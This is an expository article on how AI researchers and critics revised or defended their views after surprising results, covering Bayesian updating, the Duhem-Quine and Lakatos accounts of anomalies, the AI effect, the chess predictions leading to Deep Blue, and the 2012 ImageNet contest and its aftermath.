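# How AI researchers have responded to results that contradicted their expectations

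## How a surprising result bears on a theory, and the ways researchers can respond

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science concerned with making machines do things that people need intelligence to do. The field got its name at a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956. Since then, researchers and their critics have publicly predicted what machines would do soon, only after decades, or never. Results have contradicted many of these predictions, some because progress came early and some because it did not come.

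A capability demonstration is a public result showing that an AI system can do a particular task, such as beating a champion at a game or reaching a certain score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems that researchers use to compare systems). An expectation on record is a dated statement by a named person about whether or when such a result will come. The date matters because almost anyone can claim after a result that they expected it. An update is a change in how likely someone thinks a claim is, based on new evidence.

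Most of the recent surprises have come from neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Instead of writing the rules a network follows, developers feed it examples, measure the error in its output, and run an automatic procedure that adjusts the connection strengths to reduce the error. A large language model is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually then train further to follow instructions or to reason. Developers cannot tell from its code what a model can do, so they find out mostly by testing it. However, the training text is so large that it may contain the test questions or their answers. Researchers call this contamination, and because of it a high score can reflect memorised answers rather than skill.

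### How far one result should move a belief

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability named after the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes, gives the size of an update. Write H for a claim and E for a piece of evidence. The probability of H once E is in is

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / [P(E given H) × P(H) + P(E given not-H) × P(not-H)]

Suppose a researcher holds with 20% credence (degree of belief) that current methods suffice for some task, say a set of competition problems. If they do suffice, the researcher gives this year's system a 0.5 chance of succeeding, since a method can be good enough and a particular attempt still fail. If they do not, success would take luck or a trick, and has a probability of 0.05. The system then succeeds:

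(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8) = 0.10 / 0.14 ≈ 0.71

Credence in the claim rises from 20% to about 71%. Success was ten times as probable if the methods suffice (0.5) as if they don't (0.05), and this ratio multiplies the odds in favour of the claim, raising them from 1:4 to 10:4.

Now add a 30% chance that the test leaked into the training data, in which case the system succeeds with probability 0.5 whether or not the methods suffice. The probability of success when they do not suffice rises from 0.05 to 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.185, and the sum becomes

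0.10 / (0.10 + 0.185 × 0.8) = 0.10 / 0.248 ≈ 0.40

So a moderate suspicion of a leak keeps the researcher's credence at about 40%, but the suspicion is easy to test. If the system succeeds again on problems that were unpublished when training ended, the likelihoods return to 0.5 and 0.05, and credence rises to about 87%. If it fails, credence falls to about 26%.

The figure of 87% assumes that the second test is independent of the first. If both sets of problems came from the same website, so that either both leaked or neither did, two successes would leave the researcher roughly 45% confident, barely more than after one. Many high scores can be little better evidence than one if the same doubt applies to all of them.

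In the example, the first success also raises the probability of a leak, from 30% to about 60%. A colleague who starts with only 1% credence in the methods, but agrees on every other number, ends up about 80% sure that the test leaked and still under 3% on the methods. This colleague may be stubborn, but a perfectly consistent reasoner with the same starting point would reach the same conclusion. A clean success on fresh problems would help tell the two apart, because it should raise the consistent reasoner's credence in the methods to about 21%, and someone who stays at 3% is no longer following the rule.

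These numbers are invented, and in real disputes people argue over the likelihoods as much as over the claim. After a success, people can easily decide that it was always fairly likely, and so learn nothing from it. Precommitment, which means saying before a result what outcome would change one's mind, helps prevent this.

### The assumption that can always be added

If researchers assume a 100% chance of a leak, the two likelihoods become equal and the success has no bearing on the claim. They can always find some assumption that has this effect, as philosophers of science have known for more than a century.

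Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and historian of science, argued that nobody tests a hypothesis by itself. To derive a prediction from it, a physicist has to add other beliefs, such as beliefs about the instruments and the surroundings. When the prediction fails, at least one of these beliefs or the hypothesis itself is false, but the failure doesn't show which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts Duhem's example, Foucault's measurement of the speed of light. The theory that light is a stream of particles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but it travels slower. Most physicists concluded that the particle theory was false. Duhem replied that its defenders could have kept the particles and changed some assumption about how water acts on them.

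In the mid-twentieth century, the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point from physics to all knowledge. He held that a person can keep any belief "come what may" by changing enough of their other beliefs, even if that means dismissing a contrary observation as a hallucination. He did not recommend this, and he thought that people mostly choose the revision that disturbs their other beliefs least.

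The claim "No system of this type can do the task" predicts a low score only when combined with other beliefs: that the test measures the task, that the questions were new to the system, and that nobody helped it. After a high score, a critic has to give up either the claim or one of these beliefs, but can choose which. This choice does not make evidence useless. *Underdetermination Thesis, Duhem-Quine Thesis*, an encyclopedia article, distinguishes the claim that evidence cannot prove a theory from the much stronger claim that evidence cannot even make it probable. In the worked example, proof is impossible, but the evidence still changes the probabilities a lot.

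It is sometimes reasonable to protect a theory from a contrary result. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers kept Newton's mechanics and gave up the belief that there were only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, and the search led to Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit also differed from the prediction, so astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun. Vulcan does not exist, and the anomaly remained until Einstein's general theory of relativity explained it. Astronomers used the same reasoning in both cases, and only observation could show which planet was real.

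In *Science and Pseudoscience*, a radio talk, Lakatos (1973) proposed judging research programmes rather than single theories. Imre Lakatos was a Hungarian-born philosopher who taught in London. A programme has a "hard core" of claims that its supporters will not give up and a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. Every programme has unexplained anomalies at all times, so Lakatos judged programmes by what these adjustments lead to. In a progressive programme, they lead to predictions of new facts, some of which come true, as when Halley used Newton's theory to predict a comet's return 72 years ahead. In a degenerating programme, supporters only explain facts that are already known, using assumptions "cooked up after the event".

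The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains that a prediction counts as new only if nobody would have made it on the basis of earlier versions of the theory, rival theories, or common opinion.

Lakatos was arguing against Karl Popper, for whom a theory is scientific only if its holders will name in advance an observation that would refute it. Lakatos thought this strict form of precommitment too harsh, since even a Newtonian would have been unable to name such an observation. His gentler standard, however, sets no deadline for abandoning a programme. A degenerating programme can recover, and Lakatos saw nothing dishonest in sticking to one as long as its record stays public. The lack of a deadline is less of a problem in AI than in astronomy, because a critic who blames a score on leaked questions can write new ones, on which the score should then collapse. If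 it does, the critic has learned something. If the score holds, and the critic responds to each new set by saying the questions must have been too much like the old ones, only the protective belt of added assumptions is keeping the critic's theory from being refuted.

### Seven responses to unwelcome data

Philosophers mostly asked which responses to a surprising result are legitimate, while the psychologists Chinn and Brewer asked how people actually respond. In *The role of anomalous data in knowledge acquisition* (1993), they identified seven responses, drawing on the history of science and studies of students. *Factors that Influence How People Respond to Anomalous Data*, a conference paper with the same list, notes that only two of the seven change the theory at all, and that only one of those amounts to giving it up.

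Four terms cover most of what people do after a surprising AI result. Dismissal is denying that the result is real or that it matters. Explaining away is accepting the result but adding an assumption, such as leaked test questions, that leaves the old view intact. Reclassification is deciding after a machine succeeds that the task never needed intelligence. Absorption is taking a surprising result as normal so quickly that the earlier expectation is forgotten and nothing else changes. Set against the seven responses, they line up only roughly:

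| Response to the data | What a critic of AI might say | Nearest term |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | Nothing | Dismissal |
| Reject it as error, bad method or fraud | "Someone staged the demonstration" | Dismissal |
| Place it outside the theory's scope | "That task never took intelligence" | Reclassification |
| Leave it open for now | "My theory will account for this later" | None; a promise |
| Accept it but reinterpret it | "The score is real, but the test leaked" | Explaining away |
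| Accept it and adjust a detail | "This task, yes, but not the ones next to it" | Small revision |
| Accept it and change theories | "Current methods go further than I thought" | Real revision |

Chinn and Brewer's list doesn't include absorption, because it covers people who notice that the data conflict with what they believe, and somebody who has absorbed a result no longer notices the conflict. They accept the result completely, and may even find it dull, but they still hold the belief that led to the wrong forecast, and it could lead to another. Absorption is perhaps the hardest of these responses to detect, since the only trace is an old statement that the person who made it has stopped mentioning.

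The list also leaves out partial changes in confidence, because it only covers keeping a theory or dropping it. The researcher who went from 20% to 40% explained away part of the result and updated on the rest. Explaining away becomes a fault when the researcher gives the added assumption more weight than is justified, or never checks it.

Brewer and Chinn (1994), in *The Theory-Ladenness of Data*, measured how much prior belief affects the way people judge evidence. They divided 72 undergraduates into three groups of 24. In two of the groups, half the students read a passage arguing that dinosaurs were warm-blooded, and half read one arguing that they were cold-blooded. The control group read a neutral text on the difference. All the students then read a finding that favoured one side, about either bone tissue or the impression of a brain structure in the skull, and rated how far they believed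 it on a scale from 0 to 10. The average rating was 8.0 among students whose theory agreed with the finding, 7.8 in the control group, and 6.0 among students whose theory it contradicted. The effect therefore came almost entirely from students doubting data that contradicted their theory, rather than overrating data that supported it.

These students had held their theory for only minutes, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about researchers who have spent a career on a view. A lower rating also doesn't prove bias, because by the arithmetic above, someone with good reason to believe a theory should trust a contrary finding less. The students' reason was one passage of about 1,300 to 1,500 words, so a two-point difference seems large, but the experiment had no way to determine how large a difference would have been justified.

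An assumption added after the fact to save a theory may be right or wrong. When Louis Pasteur was arguing that life does not arise spontaneously, some experimenters found germs growing in flasks that should have been sterile. Brewer and Chinn recall that Pasteur blamed an unknown source of contamination. He was right. His opponents also added an assumption to save their theory. When no germs grew, they said that sterilising the air had destroyed whatever in it gave life.

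The essay *I defy the data* argues that scientists should feel free to say openly that they are keeping their theory and doubting the experiment. It says they currently do this covertly, by innuendo about the people who ran the experiment. Openly rejecting a result marks it as one that somebody should try to replicate soon, instead of letting it fade.

### The AI effect

People in AI have complained about reclassification for longer than any of the other responses, and they call it the AI effect. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), a paper on the views of the mathematician and computing pioneer Alan Turing, defines the effect as assuming that a task requires intelligence while machines fail at it, then deciding that it does not once a machine succeeds. The paper finds the idea in a report Turing wrote in 1948, before the field had a name. Turing wrote that if people can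 explain and predict a machine's behaviour, they have "little temptation to imagine intelligence".

The best-known description of what came to be called the AI effect is in *Machines Who Think* (1979), a history by the writer Pamela McCorduck. She wrote that each time somebody got a computer to do something, such as play good checkers, "a chorus of critics" replied that this was not thinking. The best-known slogan comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler and is usually misquoted. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter printed it as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet" in a 1979 book that also contains his forecast about chess. In *CV*, a page on his personal website, Tesler gives the original from around 1970 as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet" and adds that others gave the effect its name.

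The two versions make different claims. Hofstadter's is about the borders of a research field, which can shift without anyone changing their mind about machines. Successful work does stop being called AI in this way, and the effect is mostly harmless. *Quote* (O'Toole, 2024), a post that traces the saying through print, gives the example of programs for symbolic mathematics, which began as AI, worked well, and became part of the study of algorithms. The post also lists several jokes from the 1980s that if something works, or is useful, it isn't AI. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), a thesis on that decade's AI companies, reports much the same from people who had worked in the industry, where so many firms had failed that participants said they would no longer call a successful program AI.

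In Tesler's own version, many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something else. Krašovec (2025) argues in *The AI effect today* that people instead cannot help tying intelligence to self-awareness, and since they are sure that the machine is not aware, they deny that it is intelligent. Krašovec also observes that the denial always comes after the machine has succeeded. This is a strong claim, but one can check it case by case by comparing dates.

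People who drop a test of intelligence after a machine passes it may have reasons other than defending their earlier views. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025), a paper on what people count as intelligent, suggests that a skill has to be both valued and rare to count. Calculating machines made perfect arithmetic common, so people stopped treating it as a sign of intelligence, though it remained just as useful. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) raises the possibility that people revise their tests because they have come to understand intelligence better. Chess may be an example. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) describes how people largely gave up chess as a measure of intelligence after engines outplayed the masters by mechanically exploring possible moves. People could reasonably conclude from such a machine that a task they do by thinking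 can also be done by search.

But a lesson of this sort implies predictions. A researcher who says that a computer mastered a game by search alone implies that computers will not master games too large to search. Researchers who understand intelligence better can name the next test in advance and accept the result. If they redefine intelligence after every success and never make a forecast, it becomes hard to believe that they have learned something about it.

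### Two questions for any objection

For any objection to a capability demonstration, we can ask whether it was on record before the result and whether the next result supported it.

Checking what critics said before a result guards against hindsight. A critic who said beforehand that a benchmark's questions would leak into training data, or that a game was a poor test of intelligence, cannot have invented the objection to explain the result away. But people have warned about leakage for years, and a general warning supports a specific charge of leakage only a little. A critic who named the benchmark and predicted how far the score would fall on new questions took a much greater risk of being wrong, so that prediction, if it holds, supports the charge more.

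The next result is a better test of an idea than whether someone proposed it before the surprising result. Astronomers proposed both Neptune and Vulcan to explain orbits that had already departed from predictions, and only Neptune existed. A late objection may be a good idea that nobody had needed before, and an early one can be wrong, in which case its author should still drop it. When a system fails at something enthusiasts said it would do, their claim that the next version will manage it is also an added assumption, which can be checked by testing that version.

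## Chess: from Simon's forecast to Deep Blue, 1957–1997

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, gave a banquet speech to operations researchers in Pittsburgh. He predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. He also predicted that in the same period a computer would prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired, and that most psychological theories would take the form of computer programs or statements about them. The speech was joint work with his colleague Allen Newell and was published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). The mathematician Richard Bellman objected. In *Letter to the Editor---Reply*, Simon and Newell (1958) summarized his objection as a claim that the predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist.

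Simon's ten-year forecast did not look absurd at the time. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a hostile survey of the field, Dreyfus (1965) recounts that a program at Los Alamos had beaten a weak player on a six-by-six board in 1956. A year later, another program played two "passable amateur games" on a full board.

The main difficulty was the number of possible continuations. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) takes 30 legal moves per position as a plausible average for chess, and 7 for checkers. With those averages, there are about 118,000 six-move sequences in checkers and 729 million in chess, counting each side's moves separately. Simon expected to avoid most of this search by using heuristics, rules of thumb that would pick out the few moves worth examining. He believed that chess masters did the same, and he and Newell noted that a human player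 considers fewer than 100 positions before a move.

### What Dreyfus claimed, and the game he lost

In his paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reported that the chess program by Newell, Shaw and Simon had lost its last official game, in October 1960, to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. He added that nobody had improved the program since. "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess", he wrote, two years before Simon's deadline.

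That sentence describes 1965 and seems to have been roughly fair. But Dreyfus also had a theory of why the programs were bad. He argued that a human player first "zeroes in" on a promising part of the board without running through the alternatives, and only then counts out moves one by one. A digital computer, in his view, can only count, and chess has too many possibilities to count. He therefore put chess among the activities that digital computers could handle "to only a small extent", said that significant developments there would have to wait for an entirely different kind of computer, and concluded that "the boundary is near". He conceded that for a game with fixed rules this was "only a practical objection", because a machine could in principle calculate everything.

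Dreyfus reported a single game that a chess program lost to a child. He never claimed that a computer could not beat a person at chess, though people have often read him that way. A history of early computer chess on CASTAC, an anthropology blog, says he believed that a computer could not beat a human, "even a child".

In 1967 Dreyfus played Mac Hack, a new program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and lost in 37 moves, according to the game record in *Mac Hack VI (Computer)*. A newsletter for AI researchers reprinted the game with his own phrase about amateur chess as the only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction. He was right about that sentence, but the rest of the paper did make predictions.

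Seymour Papert, the MIT mathematician who had arranged the game, argued that Dreyfus could not say where his "boundary" was, whether or not he considered Greenblatt's program a significant development. If Dreyfus said it was not significant because it was not world champion, then the boundary lay somewhere above ordinary human play, and researchers who hoped for ordinary human competence were not deluding themselves. If he said it was significant, then the kind of evidence he had used to locate the boundary had misled him about chess and might also mislead him about translation or vision.

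The dilemma is a good one, but the game was weak evidence. Papert wrote that the machine had won "effortlessly", while Simon, quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki, called the game "a real cliffhanger between two woodpushers". A chess coach who analysed the moves in *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated* thought Dreyfus was a beginner. According to *MacHack Attack* (Wall, 2008), the program drew one game and lost four in its first tournament, for a provisional rating of 1239, a low amateur grade. Dreyfus could reasonably have dismissed the game. By 1972, though, he was writing that the program seemed to have stopped improving, as one should expect given the limits of digital computers. That prediction turned out to be wrong.

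Papert's most far-sighted point was about hardware. He wrote that even if the programs of the 1960s had failed because the task was beyond their machines, one could still ask how a computer with "a thousand or a million times as much capacity" would do, a question Dreyfus had never asked. Dreyfus had noted in a footnote that wherever anybody had compared programs with and without heuristics, in checkers, logic, pattern recognition and chess, the ones without had done as well or better. He counted this against Simon's approach, but he thought that plain search would not get far in chess because the number of possibilities grew too fast.

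Simon and Dreyfus were bitter opponents, but both believed that strong chess requires the kind of selection human players make. They disagreed only about whether anyone could program that selection. No computer had become champion by November 1967, so Dreyfus was right about the date, but he and Simon were both wrong about what strong chess requires.

### The forecast of 1979 and the machine of 1997

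Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book on minds and machines, includes a list of questions about AI with his guesses at the answers. Davis quotes the one on chess in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*. Hofstadter answered no to the question of whether there would be chess programs that could beat anyone. He thought programs might one day beat anyone at chess, but "they will not be exclusively chess programs". They would be "programs of general intelligence", as temperamental as people, and one might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. He labelled this a speculation, but it was specific enough that a machine could prove it wrong.

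World champion Garry Kasparov also underestimated chess computers. In January 1988, a journalist asked him whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000, and he answered "No way" (Scientific American, 1990). Deep Thought, a machine from Carnegie Mellon University that examined about 700,000 positions a second, beat one that year. Some of its builders then moved to IBM and built Deep Blue.

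In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) describe how their machine chose its moves. From the position on the board, it generated possible moves, the replies to them, the replies to those, and so on. An evaluation function scored the position at the end of each line by adding up weighted features, such as the value of the pieces, the safety of the king and the pawn structure. The machine then worked backwards, assuming that each side would choose its best move, and played the move with the best guaranteed outcome. Chips that could only play chess did most of this work.

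Deep Blue played Kasparov twice, over six games each time:

| | February 1996 | May 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Kasparov won 4–2 | Deep Blue won 3.5–2.5 |
| Chess chips | 216 | 480 |
| Positions searched per second | 50–100 million | 126 million on average in long searches, 330 million at most |
| Features in the evaluation function | about 6,400 | over 8,000 |

*Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, a report on the rematch, gives IBM's usual figure for Deep Blue's speed in 1997 as roughly 200 million positions a second. The machine came close to this in quiet positions. The team had decided that the search was good enough, and between the matches it spent most of its time on the evaluation function, adding features to fix particular mistakes from the 1996 games. Kasparov resigned the last game of the rematch after only 19 moves. *IBM Chess Machine Beats Humanity's Champ* (Weber, 1997) quotes him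 as telling reporters, "I lost my fighting spirit."

Deep Blue's method was only partly brute force, though people usually call it that. In three minutes it searched to a depth of about 12 moves, again counting each side's moves separately. With 30 choices at each step there are about 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> such sequences, but at 126 million positions a second the machine could look at only about 23 billion. It could still reach that depth because a standard procedure lets a program skip a line once the line provably cannot affect the choice of move. The team also made the machine follow forcing lines, such as a series of checks, much further than quiet ones, which reduced the general depth by about two moves. Neither way of selecting lines was anything like a master's glance at the board.

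### Four responses

Simon, Hofstadter and the philosopher John Searle spoke to the New York Times in February 1996, in a report that The Spokesman-Review ran as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. Kasparov had just won his match against Deep Blue after losing the first game. Of the four, only the computer scientist Drew McDermott was writing after Kasparov's defeat in 1997.

Simon said that he "would call what Deep Blue does thinking". He held that thought consisted of recognising patterns and searching selectively, and Deep Blue did some of both, though in different proportions from a person. He also admitted he had not understood that brute force, rather than selectivity, would bring computers level with people. This was a real concession, since selectivity had been the centre of his research programme, but he kept his definition of thinking.

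Searle compared Deep Blue to a pocket calculator. He said chess was mathematically "a trivial game", "not like football or war", because both players can see everything and every position has an optimal move. Human intelligence, he argued, requires consciousness, and a computer doesn't worry about its next move. He had already published a book against the possibility of mechanical thought, so he could not be accused of inventing this objection to explain away the match. The objection's weakness is that no chess result could have counted against it. *How Hard Is Chess*, an essay in Time, also denied that the machine had a mind, any more than a flowerpot has one, but concluded more boldly that machines could do all sorts of things that people had thought only minds could do.

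Hofstadter had treated chess in his book as a creative pursuit comparable to music and literature, but he gave up that view. "I used to think chess required thought", he said. "Now, I realize it doesn't." He said Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but a machine could bypass deep thinking, just as one can fly without flapping wings. He now distinguished chess from music and literature, saying it was cerebral but had no emotional depth. He would find it "a terrible thing" if a computer ever produced music or literature at an artistic level.

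This is a very pure case of reclassification, and Hofstadter was open about it. He said what he used to believe, admitted that he had changed his mind, and named what would alarm him next. Davis, a computer scientist who was also writing between the two matches, was more protective of him. Davis called the 1979 speculation "thoroughly disproved", but argued that Hofstadter had been right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov won by stepping back from the game and working out where the machine was weak. Davis added that the point would stand even if a later program overcame this ability, as one did a year later. His argument is awkward because he offered Kasparov's victory as proof of a claim while ruling out in advance that Kasparov's defeat could refute it.

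McDermott (1997) opened *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, the long version of a New York Times article, by recalling his own error. After the 1996 match, he had told his introductory AI class that computers would need many years to challenge the best players. He wrote that he and many others "have been proved wrong", and that people were now rushing to assure everyone that the machine was not really intelligent. He agreed, but only because Deep Blue was so narrow. It could not recognise a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won.

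He thought the usual argument, that Deep Blue merely searched "blindly", was a bad one. To deny that Deep Blue thinks about chess, he wrote, is like denying that an airplane flies on the grounds that its wings stay still. Any real explanation of intelligence, he argued, has to break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, such as the activity of a single neuron. Suppose a grandmaster's skill consists largely of comparing the position with 10,000 others that he has studied. We call this insight because the grandmaster is unaware of the comparing, but we would call a computer blind if we could watch it go through the same positions.

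Hofstadter had used the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. He likened playing chess to flying and thinking to flapping, and concluded that the machine played without thinking. McDermott likened thinking itself to flying, with flapping as just the human way of doing it. They agreed on every fact about the machine. The comparison cannot settle which of them was right, but their expectations of what machines would do next can be checked against what happened.

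### Who was right about what came next

Deep Blue's methods did not generalise. Its chips had a chessboard built into the silicon, and most of its 8,000 features, such as pins and passed pawns, mean nothing outside chess. In the August 1997 journal issue that carried *The Implications of Deep Blue vs Kasparov* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), Simon and Munakata were introduced as expecting powerful applications from the machine. Search and parallel computing had other uses, but Deep Blue did not lead to a program that could read or see. People who said they had learned more about chess than about intelligence from the victory were right on this point.

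Hofstadter's reclassification was therefore partly sound. A champion chess program turned out not to need general intelligence, so it was reasonable to stop treating chess as a test of it. But he had forecast the opposite, believing that a machine could not reach the top of a single deep human skill without most of the rest of a mind. If this belief was wrong about chess, he had some reason to trust it less about music and writing, which he had once grouped with chess. Instead he concluded that chess was an exception. He kept that view for a long time, and reversed his broader view of AI only in 2023, after large language models could write.

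Searle's reason for calling chess trivial was a poor guide to what would be difficult. Go, the East Asian board game, is trivial in the same sense, since both players see the whole board, yet machines needed almost two more decades to beat the best players, and they did it by combining learning with search. Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster also quoted in the 1996 report, did better by naming the next tests: a computer that plays Go, or one that can fill in a tax return without triggering an audit. "Chess Isn't Tough Enough", a paper at AAAI's 1997 workshop *Deep Blue Versus Kasparov*, made much the same point.

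Simon's chess forecast came true after forty years instead of ten. His forecast that a computer would prove an important new theorem took about as long, if the one that a computer at Argonne National Laboratory proved in 1996 counts as important. He was wrong about the timing and largely wrong about the method, but right that digital computers would succeed, which Dreyfus had doubted.

McDermott probably handled the result best. He admitted a dated error, rejected a comforting excuse, and still described the machine's limits accurately. His argument about blind steps has also aged well, because later systems that could hold a conversation were also made of steps that look unintelligent one at a time. But in the same article he also wrote that there were "no big breakthroughs on the horizon" and predicted that progress would come from many small improvements. His example of misplaced excitement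 was neural networks, which the press and some philosophers had hailed as a revolution but AI researchers had come to treat as one more technique that seemed to work some of the time.

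## Image recognition: the vision field and neural networks, 2012–2014

The low opinion of neural networks that McDermott described in 1997 was still common in 2012 among researchers in computer vision, the branch of AI that tries to get machines to recognise what is in an image. Within about two years, most of them had justifiably changed their minds, mainly because of one contest result and the follow-up work it prompted.

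### What vision researchers believed

A computer receives a photograph as a grid of numbers for the colour at each point. Almost all of these numbers change when a dog turns its head or the light fades, so a program has to convert them into features, measurements that stay roughly the same as long as the object is the same. Before 2012 researchers designed these features by hand. Two of the most successful designs, SIFT and HOG, record how strongly the edges in each small block of an image run in each direction. The program learned from examples only at the last step, when it matched combinations of features to objects.

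A convolutional neural network learns the features as well. Its first layer passes small filters over the whole image, each responding to some local pattern, and later layers combine these responses into larger patterns. Training on images that people have labelled sets the filters, so nobody has to specify the patterns. Yann LeCun, a French computer scientist, built networks of this kind that banks were using to read cheques by the mid-1990s. But LeCun and others had little success with larger and more complex images, and many researchers moved on to other methods, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*.

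Around 2012, the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators. According to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the reason was that the paper used neural networks and therefore gave no insight into how to design a vision system. In the same account, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton write that most vision researchers assumed a network could never learn to classify objects in natural images just from labelled examples.

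They were hardly neutral, since they had built the network that proved the field wrong, and LeCun had once worked under Hinton. But Jitendra Malik, a vision researcher at Berkeley, describes the field in much the same way. About five years after the result, he wrote that mainstream researchers had not believed neural networks could compete with their hand-designed features, and added, "I was one of those skeptics".

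The sceptics had evidence that neural networks did well on small collections such as MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that vision researchers regarded as a toy, but not on the benchmarks they cared about. They were right about the networks that existed, but many wrongly concluded that networks with many layers were too hard to train. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton say that such networks had needed far more labelled data and computation. Papert had raised this possibility for chess programs, but few vision researchers seem to have considered it for LeCun's networks. The network that won in 2012 had 60 million adjustable connection strengths, compared with 60,000 in the one LeCun described in 1998.

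Malik also recalls telling Hinton, before the result, that results on the real-world datasets vision researchers used would change the field's mind. This was a loose precommitment, since Malik named no score or date. We also have only his later recollection of the conversation. His actions after the result are better evidence that he meant it.

### The 2012 contest

Fei-Fei Li, who had little interest in neural networks, created the dataset that settled the question. In 2007 she began collecting millions of labelled photographs, and a mentor told her that she had taken the idea "way too far". The collection, ImageNet, came out in 2009 with 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories. In 2010 she turned part of it into an annual contest to attract attention to the dataset.

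Contestants received about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories, and their programs had to label 150,000 others. The main score was the top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label was not among a program's five best guesses. The organisers kept the test labels secret, as they explain in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), their history of the contest. The best team in 2010 had an error of 28.2%, and the winner in 2011 did only slightly better. Li later wrote that, if ImageNet had been a bet, it was time to wonder whether they had lost.

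The results page from ImageNet (2012) lists six teams in the main classification task. Five used hand-designed features. The sixth, from the University of Toronto, entered the neural network now known as AlexNet, after Alex Krizhevsky. It won with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, a team mostly from the University of Tokyo.

The Toronto team used extra training images for its best entry, but these were not enough to explain the result, because the team's entry trained only on the images supplied to everyone had an error of 16.4%. The margin was also unlikely to be luck. The best three teams with hand-designed features were within one percentage point of each other, and AlexNet was about ten points ahead of all of them. It also beat the runner-up in nearly every category, according to ImageNet's analysis.

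Li was incredulous at first, and wrote that most of her colleagues thought of the neural network as "a dusty artifact encased in glass". Krizhevsky presented the winning result in October 2012 at a workshop in Florence, where LeCun stood up and said, "This is proof." The result showed that a neural network could win the ImageNet contest, but it was less clear whether it proved anything more. ImageNet's published programme for the workshop included half an hour for discussion after the talk.

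Malik was there, and recalls that everyone was impressed but that people disagreed about how general the result was. They questioned whether the method would work for other tasks, such as finding objects within an image, and whether other groups could reproduce it or it was fragile. They also asked what guaranteed a good solution, since training improves a network in small steps and can settle on a solution that is better only than similar ones.

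Researchers could have used any of these doubts as an excuse to ignore AlexNet. But experiments could test the first two, and Malik says that both sceptics and believers went back to their laboratories to run them.

### Malik's own test

Malik worked on the first question with three colleagues, including Girshick and Donahue. In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, they stated it precisely, asking how far the ImageNet result would carry over to object detection on PASCAL VOC, an established benchmark on which progress had been slow since 2010. A detection program has to identify the objects in an image and draw a box around each one.

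Their system, R-CNN, first uses an existing vision method to propose about 2,000 regions of the image that might contain an object. It stretches or squeezes each region to a fixed size, then uses a network of AlexNet's design to turn it into a list of 4,096 numbers. A separate simple classifier for each type of object scores the list, and the system discards regions that overlap too much with a higher-scoring one.

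PASCAL had too few labelled images to train such a large network from scratch, so the team first trained it on ImageNet and then continued training it on PASCAL, a second stage they call fine-tuning.

On the 2010 version of PASCAL VOC, R-CNN scored 54%, against 33% for a well-known detector based on HOG features. The score, mean average precision, is higher when a program finds more of the objects and raises fewer false alarms, and 100% is perfect. The comparison with 33% slightly overstates the advance, because the best earlier system on the leaderboard had reached 40%. A system that started from the same kind of proposed regions but described them with hand-designed features scored 35%, so most of the improvement came from the features that the network had learned. The team submitted each of the two main versions of R-CNN to the test server only once, so it could not have tuned the system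 by repeatedly checking the test score.

R-CNN appeared as a technical report in November 2013, 13 months after Florence. Malik had doubted the method, asked for evidence on the field's own data, raised a further question when the first evidence arrived, and then helped answer it against his earlier view. He had changed the test from classification to detection, but detection was a harder task that vision researchers already cared about, and he accepted the answer when it came. His question about the training procedure never got a theoretical answer. He later wrote that there was still no convincing proof that the procedure was reliable, but that it worked in so many settings that he was content to leave the explanation to theorists.

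The objection that had reportedly sunk LeCun's paper also remained partly valid, because a low error rate does not tell anyone how to design a vision system. Girshick and colleagues conceded that HOG-like features are easier to understand than their own. To find out what their network had learned, they looked for the image regions that most strongly activated individual units. Some units responded to people, some to text, and some to patterns of dots. This gives some insight into one network, though much less than a designer has into a hand-built system. Researchers seem to have accepted less understanding in return for much better results, a change in what they valued as well as in what they believed.

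### How quickly the field switched

The contest's records show how fast the method spread. The table combines the 2012 results with ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* (2013) and its 2014 results. It includes three groups that AlexNet had beaten.

| Classification task | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams using convolutional networks | 1 of 6 | 16 of 18 | almost all |
| Lowest error | 15.3% | 11.2% | 6.7% |
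| Oxford's best entry | 27.0% | 15.2% | 7.3% |
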